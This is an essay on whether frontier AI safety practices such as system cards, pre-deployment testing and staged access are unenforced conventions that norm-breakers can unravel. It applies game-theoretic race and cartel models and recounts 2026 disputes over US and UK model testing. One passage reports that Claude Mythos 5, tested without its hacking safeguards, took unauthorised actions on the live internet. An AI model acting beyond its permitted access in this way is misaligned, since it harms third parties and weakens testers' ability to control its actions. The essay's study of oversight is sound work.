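# Do frontier AI safety practices rest on conventions that fail when norm-breakers arrive?

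## What is a convention, and why might AI safety practices count as one?

A convention is a rule that people in a given role treat as binding although no court or regulator enforces it. For example, a bill passed by the British Parliament becomes law only with royal assent. No court could punish a monarch who withheld it, but monarchs give it on their ministers' advice, and none has refused since 1708. By contrast, the law requires the directors of a British company to file its accounts every year, and a court can fine them if they fail to.

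Many of the leading AI companies' safety practices started closer to the monarch's case than to the directors'. The companies let outsiders test a model before release, give it to a few users before everyone else, and publish reports on what might go wrong. No statute required these practices when they began. A norm-breaker is a company, executive or official who disregards such a rule, openly or quietly, while others in the same role follow it. The damage a norm-breaker can do depends on the kind of rule.

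### Laws, promises and habits

Conventions can matter as much as laws, but nobody has the job of enforcing them. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1981 that the federal government could lawfully amend the constitution without the provinces' consent, but that doing so would breach convention where provincial powers were at stake. Those who breach a convention can still face criticism and lose supporters. Any such penalty, from public criticism to a fine, is a sanction.

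A published promise has an author and a date, and it can exist before anyone has acted on it. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies did not set a deadline for hiring the outside auditors until December, when they chose the 31st of that month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

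Companies can also be slow to keep a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published one (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Companies can also withdraw a promise. Twitter announced in May 2023 that it would leave the European Union's voluntary code on misinformation. In *Shaping new norms for AI*, Baronchelli (2024) used this case to illustrate the risk that companies will stop following a voluntary code.

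Legal scholars disagree about whether a promise can create a convention outright. Perry and Tucker, in *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions*, argue that it can if an existing practice already gives someone the power to lay down rules. British ministers accept that the prime minister may make rules for them, so many rules in the Ministerial Code bind ministers because a prime minister wrote them down. Sceptics reply that a convention has to emerge from practice. AI developers have no one in the prime minister's position. The nearest equivalent would be a settled understanding among them that whoever signs a joint pledge is bound by it, and the Seoul numbers make that hard to assert. A convention among developers looks more likely to form gradually. In Perry and Tucker's example, some wealthy people declare that they will leave most of their money to charity and urge others to do the same,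 and over time this becomes a rule among the very rich. The declaration starts the process, and the rule exists once enough people act on it and accept it.

A habit is more stable than a convention in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what people expect others to do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects others to. Similarly, a developer that tested its models purely because faulty products lose customers would have a habit of testing, and a rival's decision to stop would give it no reason to do the same.

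### Jennings's three questions

Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer of the mid-twentieth century, proposed identifying a convention by asking what the precedents are, whether the people in them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. In his view, a single precedent might be enough if there was a good reason for the rule, but a long run of precedents without a reason would prove nothing unless the people involved clearly regarded themselves as bound.

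Perry and Tucker find a flaw in the question about belief. If a convention begins because people believe it already binds them, then the first people to believe this were wrong, and every such convention would begin with a mistake. They therefore replace belief with acceptance, an idea from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. People accept a convention when they proceed on the basis that those in the role *ought* to act this way, praise them when they do, criticise them when they don't, and regard such criticism as fair. On the revised test, a convention exists when people in the role act in the required way often enough and enough of those concerned accept that they ought to.

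In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asked what becomes of Jennings's test when a prime minister announces that a convention others have accepted does not bind him. If the test required every actor to feel bound, any one of them could abolish a convention by denying it. The repaired test requires only that enough actors feel bound, so a convention survives a lone refusal. But "enough" is vague, and the vagueness matters more in a group of six companies than in a parliament of several hundred members.

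### Rules nobody gains by breaking, and rules people are tempted to break

Philosophers often use the word "convention" more narrowly than lawyers do. For David Lewis, whose 1969 book revived the subject, a convention solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people can match their actions in several ways and mainly want to match. Driving on the right is the standard example, since a driver who departs from the rule alone risks a collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition, under which everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers universal conformity as long as all but one already conform. The definition also requires that another rule, such as driving on the left, would have worked if everyone had followed it, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows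 that everyone knows it, and so on.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for a different situation, in which people can gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready and can either test it for two months or ship it immediately. Bicchieri's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook example, fit this case well enough. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

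| | B tests | B ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships at once** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by testing. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by testing. A does better by shipping in either case, and so does B, so both ship and get 1 each when they could have gotten 3 each by testing.

A norm works by changing how A ranks the four outcomes. On Bicchieri's account, someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks joint restraint first, both sides cheating second, cheating a partner who cooperates third, and being the only one to hold back last. With that ranking, A tests if A expects B to test, and ships if A expects B to ship. The dilemma becomes a coordination problem, but only while A knows the rule, believes that enough others follow it, and believes that enough others expect A to follow it. Some people also need to think that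 others might punish a breach. When these expectations fail, people go back to the original game and look after themselves.

A norm-breaker therefore has far more power over a social norm than over a coordination convention. A driver on the wrong side of the road gets hurt, and everyone else keeps driving on the right. Changing a convention like that takes many people. Baronchelli cites experiments in which a committed minority had to reach about 25% of the group before the rest switched. A developer that breaks a testing norm, by contrast, gets the payoff of 4 while its rivals are still testing, and rivals who notice have less reason to expect others to comply. In Bicchieri's theory, each follower of a norm has a personal threshold for how many others must conform. One cheat among half a dozen AI companies is a large part of the evidence about how many will conform, while one among millions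 of taxpayers hardly changes anyone's estimate.

Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may outlive other norms because nobody sees the breaches, but may then decay very quickly once people learn how widespread the cheating is. Testing inside a company is private in this way. People can also dodge a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. A developer would be doing something similar if it labelled a launch a "preview" to avoid its own rules for releases.

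AI safety practice contains both conventions and social norms. Most of the policies METR compared cover the same dangers, chiefly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. A shared list makes results easier to compare, and a company gains little by inventing its own, so the list resembles a convention such as driving on the right. Other practices cost a company money, such as delaying a profitable model for tests or publishing the model's faults where competitors can read them. These are social norms in Bicchieri's sense, and they are the ones a norm-breaker threatens.

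### The companies and their practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four things that these companies do might be conventions.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for and which safeguards those abilities require. The first appeared in September 2023. Of the twelve that METR compared, all described safeguards for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. California has since turned this convention into enforceable law. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still defines its own danger thresholds.

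*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Developers do much of it themselves and give outside testers access by agreement. METR, one such tester, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that gave it access for trial risk assessments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to test the most advanced models before release and for the law to require this testing.

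*Staged access* means giving a new model to selected users first and widening access later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing larger versions over several months while it watched for misuse. The delay gives the developer time to find faults and gives others, such as people who defend computer systems, time to prepare.

*Information sharing* means telling the public, governments or rival developers about a model's risks, test results and incidents. The most familiar example is the system card (also called a model card), a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe how the model was tested and what the results were.

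### Is the system card a convention?

Publishing a system card with a new model has many precedents. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google have since published similar reports with many of their major models. There are exceptions, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card.

It is harder to establish whether the companies believe themselves bound. A developer might publish a card out of duty or to impress business customers, and the document would look the same either way. Under Hart's notion of acceptance, an observer can check how people react when a card fails to appear. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4 in terms of obligation, which is decent evidence of acceptance among researchers but weaker evidence about the executives who decide when a model ships.

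The reason for the rule is that outsiders cannot see how a company trained a model or which tests it failed, so without a report they have to take its safety on trust. Under Jennings's standard, a rule with a good reason needs fewer precedents, so the system card probably qualifies as a convention, though it is young and it is uncertain whether executives feel bound by it. The practice also has some legal backing in California, where Senate Bill 53 now requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

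### Three kinds of norm-breaker

A new company may never have accepted the rule. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm for one group and not for another. A newcomer may have signed no pledge and have no precedents of its own to live up to. Its effect on the established companies depends on whether they count it among the "others" whose conduct they watch, and they probably will if it is winning their customers.

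An executive at an existing company is more like the monarch. The company has made promises and has a record of keeping them, and the executive has the formal authority to set both aside. The executive can also do so quietly. If they cut a testing period from two months to one week, the system card may look much the same, and only the staff will know the difference.

A government can break conventions that other governments or its own predecessors have observed, for instance by pressing a developer to remove a safeguard or by ending official testing that developers had come to expect. Although it releases no competing model, it can change every company's incentives at once by rewarding developers that drop their restraint or by signaling that they will face no sanctions. Developers that followed the norm mainly because they feared sanctions would then have the least reason to continue following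 it.

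## When does restraint survive without anyone to enforce it?

If two developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, both will ship untested models. But AI developers release new models several times a year, so each can respond to what its rivals did last time. If they care enough about later releases, the prospect of such responses can keep them all testing without a regulator.

### The repeated game

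In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation, T, is what a developer earns by shipping while its rival tests (4 in the earlier example). The reward, R, is what each earns when both test (3), and the punishment, P, is what each earns when both ship (1). The discount factor, d, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A developer with d = 0.9 values a payoff 10% less for each round it has to wait.

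Suppose both developers follow a "grim trigger" strategy: they test for as long as the other has always tested, and ship untested models forever after the first breach. A developer that keeps testing earns R in every round, a stream worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A developer that cheats earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP / (1 − d). Restraint lasts if testing is worth at least as much as cheating:

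R / (1 − d) ≥ T + dP / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating, and the bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each round of punishment. In the example, the threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. With d = 0.9, testing is worth 30 and cheating 13. With d = 0.2, testing is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so the developer cheats.

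A low d can come from impatience or from the chance that the next round never comes. If a company values next round's payoff at 95% of today's, but sees a 10% chance that the rivalry ends first, its d is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. In the simulated AI race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the game ends with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onward, so from that point even a perfectly patient player has a d of 0.8. The random ending matters because if both players knew which round was the last, they would cheat in it, since nobody could punish them afterward. That would remove the punishment for cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

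A high d makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Shipping forever is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to ship does best by shipping too. Developers sustain the norm by threatening to punish a rival's untested launch with an untested launch of their own, which is what the norm exists to prevent.

### More firms and slower detection

Economists have worked out the effect of numbers for cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high by not undercutting each other. In the standard model, n identical firms share a profit of π equally. A firm that shaves its price captures all of π for one period, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. So T = π, R = π/n and P = 0, and the condition becomes

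d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that a firm with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards. If d reflects only an interest rate, two firms can sustain the arrangement at any rate up to 100% per period, but ten firms need a rate of 11% or less.

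Slow detection has a similar effect. If rivals take k periods to notice and respond, the cheat collects π for k periods, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for two firms whose prices stay fixed for k periods, and the algebra is the same for n firms. The left-hand side is today's value of a payoff that arrives when the cheating is discovered. The last column below shows the longest delay in discovery at which a firm would still show restraint, if it values next year's profits at 70% of this year's.

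| Firms | Minimum d, response after 1 period | Minimum d, response after 4 periods | Longest delay at 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 23 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 7 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 3 months |

Evidence of cheating may also be ambiguous. In one version of the model, each of two firms sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival secretly cut prices. It has to start a price war either way, because otherwise cheating would be safe. If demand vanishes with probability m in each period, restraint requires d ≥ 1 / (2(1 − m)). At m = 0.2 the threshold is 0.625, and once m exceeds one half, no amount of patience is enough. AI developers face the same ambiguity when a rival ships surprisingly fast, since the rival may have automated its tests or skipped them.

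The threat of entry weakens restraint even before anyone enters. If an entrant wipes out a period's profits with probability m, two incumbents can sustain restraint only if their discount factor d, the weight they put on next period's profits, is at least 1 / (2 − m). The requirement rises with m because a price war deters a firm less when it may lose the profits anyway. Small firms also need to value future profits more. A firm with a share s of the market needs d ≥ 1 − s, so one with 5% needs a discount factor of at least 0.95. A new AI developer with few customers is in roughly this position.

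### How far the cartel model fits AI developers

Frontier developers are few, and they release models often enough to respond to a rival's breach within months. In those respects they resemble a cartel that could hold together. In the standard model of repeated price competition, a cartel of six equal firms can hold only if each firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 83 cents or more today.

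The model probably overstates the gain from cheating. A firm that undercuts a cartel takes every customer, whereas a developer that skips two months of tests takes only some of them. In the first example, cutting the temptation from 4 to 3.2 lowers the required d from one third to about 0.09. But customers can't see tests the way they see prices, so detection should be slower and less certain among AI developers than among most sellers.

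The assumption that fits AI worst is that the game continues. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an outsider that, with probability ρ in each period, invents something that drives the existing firms out of business. This risk effectively lowers the firms' discount factor from d to (1 − ρ)d. Five firms with d = 0.95 can sustain restraint only if ρ is below about 16%, and above 20% they can't sustain it however patient they are. These limits are too optimistic for AI if one developer could win outright, because in the model cheating doesn't improve a firm's chance of winning. A developer that believes its next model could settle the contest, and that skipping tests would get it there first, has no future benefits from restraint to lose.

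Whether AI development has such a finish line is uncertain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls the case for one speculative and says the contest might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. It adds that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a one-off game even without a finish line, because regulators and courts could not respond in time. The executives' beliefs about this matter as much as the truth, since those beliefs determine d.

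### One defector or six

The repeated game treats all firms alike, but some developers would drop a safety practice as soon as one rival did, and others would hold out longer. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies this kind of variation using the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does, the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

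If six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all six will stop testing. The first stops unprompted, its defection is enough for the second to stop, two defections are enough for the third, and so on. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first developer stops, because none of the others will stop after a single defection.

The two industries have almost the same average threshold (2.5 and 2.67). Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first industry was reckless and the second responsible, apart from one bad company. Granovetter warned against this inference in his original example, where 100 people riot or 99 of them watch, depending on one person's threshold.

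The stable industry is also fragile. If a seventh developer with a threshold of 0 joins, there are two defectors. Both developers with a threshold of 2 then defect, making four, and the rest follow. So a norm's survival after one breach is weak evidence that it would survive a second. By the same arithmetic, persuading or compelling one developer at the right point in the sequence can keep the rest from defecting.

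The model takes thresholds as given, but nobody outside the companies can confidently infer their thresholds from their published policies. It also counts every defection equally, though developers presumably care more about a defection by the market leader than one by a distant follower.

The 25% figure that Baronchelli cites for committed minorities comes from an experiment on a different sort of rule. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Both earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who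 kept using a different name whatever happened.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of players, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, a majority of the other players switched, and in most groups nearly all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

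Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. It also comes from a pure coordination game, in which players were rewarded only for choosing the same name. That makes it a reasonable guide to how developers might switch from one shared list of dangers to another. With a costly practice such as delaying a launch, developers can gain by defecting, so a smaller minority could probably break the norm, and a larger one might be needed to build it. The groups were also several times the size of the frontier industry, which has six companies, so 25% of it would be one and a half companies.

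### Races in which everyone can lose

A cartel's price war ruins only profits. Models written specifically for AI add the possibility of a disaster that also hurts the company that cheats. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this added risk may not be enough to make companies careful.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

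If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
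|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities usually raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of every team's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk.

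This need not contradict the repeated game, in which fast detection supports restraint. Armstrong and colleagues consider the effect of knowing who is ahead in a race that happens once. In the repeated game, restraint depends on knowing who broke the rule and having enough time to respond. A policy of sharing information could reveal both who is ahead and who broke the rule, so its effect on safety depends partly on what companies share.

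Two papers from 2026 model companies that can watch and respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange in January 2026 between Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

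If each firm sees instantly when the other stops, neither keeps racing once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the yearly rate at which further progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still. For example, a firm whose profits would grow 8% a year with further development would stop once the risk of disaster reached 8% a year. It can stop safely because its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

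When news of a stop travels too slowly, this reasoning fails, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. Doubt about the rival can be just as damaging, even when neither firm is a norm-breaker. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops, which describes a committed norm-breaker well. With low trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can even backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, the early stop becomes stable again.

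Their second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading model gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single figure that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

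- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because even joint restraint is worth less to them than joint racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even next to a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers are then enough to support restraint.

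Detection matters in the middle case. A firm that hides its progress for a time L can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. If the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff however far ahead the firms race, the safe pace survives only up to a maximum L. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. They suggest that companies could shorten the detection lag by admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as METR who follow a company's internal research before anything reaches the public.

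*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar choice between two states. Each either races towards AI far beyond human ability, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. If the perceived harm from a catastrophe is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it is low and the states are about equally advanced, both race. Between these extremes, there are conditions under which each will pause if it trusts the other to, and others under which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This last case suggests that a norm-breaker is more likely to be a state that is behind than one that is ahead.

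I would not put much weight on the exact cutoffs in any of these models.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms know how dangerous the technology is, but real executives disagree greatly about the danger. An executive who thinks it is close to zero will think racing is worthwhile in every situation. Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a two-player race, leaves the formal treatment of more players to later work.

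### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and her co-authors approached the problem from the other direction and asked which changes would make a company more willing to cooperate. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival testing, and let S be what it earns by testing while the rival ships (0 in the example). In a single round, it tests if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared benefit from cooperating (a higher R), less harm from being the only one to hold back (a higher S), less advantage from exploiting a rival's restraint (a lower T), and a worse outcome when everybody defects (a lower P).

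With the original payoffs, a developer does better by skipping tests however much it trusts its rival, since the expected payoff is 3p from testing and 3p + 1 from skipping, where p is the probability that the rival tests. Suppose customers punish a developer for skipping tests that its rival carried out, so that T falls from 4 to 2. The developer then tests if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. If buyers also pay extra for a tested model, raising S to 0.5, that threshold falls to one third. Neither change involves a regulator, although a fine could also lower T.

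### A checklist for safety practices

These results suggest five questions to ask about any practice. A good answer to one can make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a practice that requires little sacrifice can survive even if violations take a long time to detect.

1. Few actors: how many developers have to hold back for the practice to work, and can a newcomer compete without adopting it?
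2. Quick detection: how soon would others learn of a breach, and could they tell it apart from an innocent explanation? A missing system card is obvious on the day of release, but a shortened test may never come to light.
3. Credible sanctions: who would make the norm-breaker pay, and would they still want to do so after the breach? Customers who can switch to another product are more believable enforcers than rivals who would have to endanger the public.
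4. Low gain from defection: how much time, money or technical lead does a developer get by ignoring the practice while others observe it?
5. Long horizon: does the developer expect to face the same rivals, customers and officials many more times, or does it think that the next model could decide the race?

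## Does testing before release depend on the developer's consent?

In the United States and Britain, outsiders nearly always need the developer's consent to test a model before release, because neither American federal law nor British law obliges developers to give them access. Some developers sign contracts that give testers rights, but they do so voluntarily.

The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under President Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British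 institute's budget. METR, the nonprofit that compared the safety frameworks, makes its own agreements with companies.

### From the request to the release

| Step | US government | UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The government invites developers (goodwill) | The institute arranges access with developers (goodwill) | Anthropic engages METR (contract) |
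| What access? | Tests of hacking ability, on unpublished terms (goodwill) | The model, at least once without its cyber safeguards (goodwill) | A company report, or a wider set of internal data (contract) |
| How long? | Up to 30 days (an order sets the limit, goodwill provides the model) | As long as the developer allows (goodwill) | As agreed, often after release (contract) |
| Who may publish? | The government, though CAISSI has stopped publishing | The institute, which risks losing access to the next model (goodwill) | METR, after Anthropic's redactions (contract) |
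| Who can stop a release? | Nobody, under the testing order | Nobody | Nobody |

The British institute has used its access to publish an incident that was awkward for a developer. In one of its cybersecurity tests, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran the model without its safeguards against hacking. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute itself reported the incident on 4 August. A tester that reports such an incident needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

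Smaller testers have even less leverage. An employee of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, commented under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that they wished the US government would require labs to give groups like theirs access. Without such a requirement, the employee supposed, it was up to each lab to arrange the tests. The companies' 2024 pledge in Seoul did little to change this, since it asked them to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

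### Up to 30 days, by invitation

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

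The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The 30 days are a maximum, which protects the developer's schedule more than the tester's. Under that wording, a developer could offer a week and still be taking part, or offer nothing without breaking any rule.

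The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for the tests, and a White House official said they met the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments that developers may decline. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met in Washington to review what Forlini calls the current draft, so the text may not have been final. The White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

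Secrecy makes it harder for the framework to become a convention. Outsiders cannot criticise a developer for falling short of a standard they have never seen, and a new company outside the group may not know what its rivals are doing. Rivals may also have trouble telling a full review from a token one. There might be good security reasons for hiding the test questions, but they apply less to basic terms such as which models qualify and how long each review lasted.

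The government has had more influence over releases than the order gives it. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Yet a White House official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The government had also used export controls that month to take two Anthropic models off the market. A developer that volunteers a model for testing knows the government can hurt it in other ways, so its consent is partly a response to pressure.

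### Washington before London

The US administration has also used this influence to try to delay another government's tests. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

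Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations, and it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not test these either, which made Opus 5.5 the second model Anthropic had withheld from it within a month.

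OpenAI's response is less clear. The reports establish that it received the request but not that it changed its plans as a result. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation before publication.

The request was nominally about the order of testing, and the British could still test a model after the Americans had finished. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, British testers cannot find faults in time to influence the release. Their tests would then serve a different purpose, such as helping the British government defend its own computer systems.

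The administration official defended the request by telling Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the companies had for some time followed one custom in letting the British institute test models early, while the US government believed in a conflicting one. Without published rules, it is hard to tell whether the policy was old or the official was presenting a new demand as an established one.

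The request upset a convention only if developers accepted that they ought to give the British institute early access. Neither company is reported to have publicly objected to the request on the grounds that it owed the institute access. This is weak evidence that their executives regarded early access as a favour, because a company that felt obliged to give it would also have had reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

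On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, and that American developers could again give the British institute early access without getting into trouble. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety efforts. The reversal did not fully restore the position before September, when the institute seemed to need only the developer's consent. Everyone involved now knows that a request from Washington can interrupt the institute's work, so in practice it needs the US administration's consent too.

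Funding does not remove the need for the developer's consent. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it had no way to require access to a model built by an American company.

### CAISSI and the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the American testing centre, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. Cairncross's office is the office that reportedly asked the companies to keep their models from the British.

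In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. ABC News, which carried the story, describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its independence apparently also depended on custom, since an informal request was enough to change who its staff answered to.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. A new director lasted only days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has run it on an acting basis since then.

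The centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. Nobody outside the government can now compare its findings with what the White House said about them, which makes the fears harder to assess.

The new arrangement also poses risks to developers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the discretion in Trump's order could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. A developer can more easily justify giving an unreleased model to technical staff in the Commerce Department than to people who report to its opponent in a lawsuit. If testing comes to look partisan, even a developer that takes safety seriously may hesitate to take part.

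### What METR saw

METR depends on companies more directly, since no government backs it. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how candid such a tester can be and how little information it may have.

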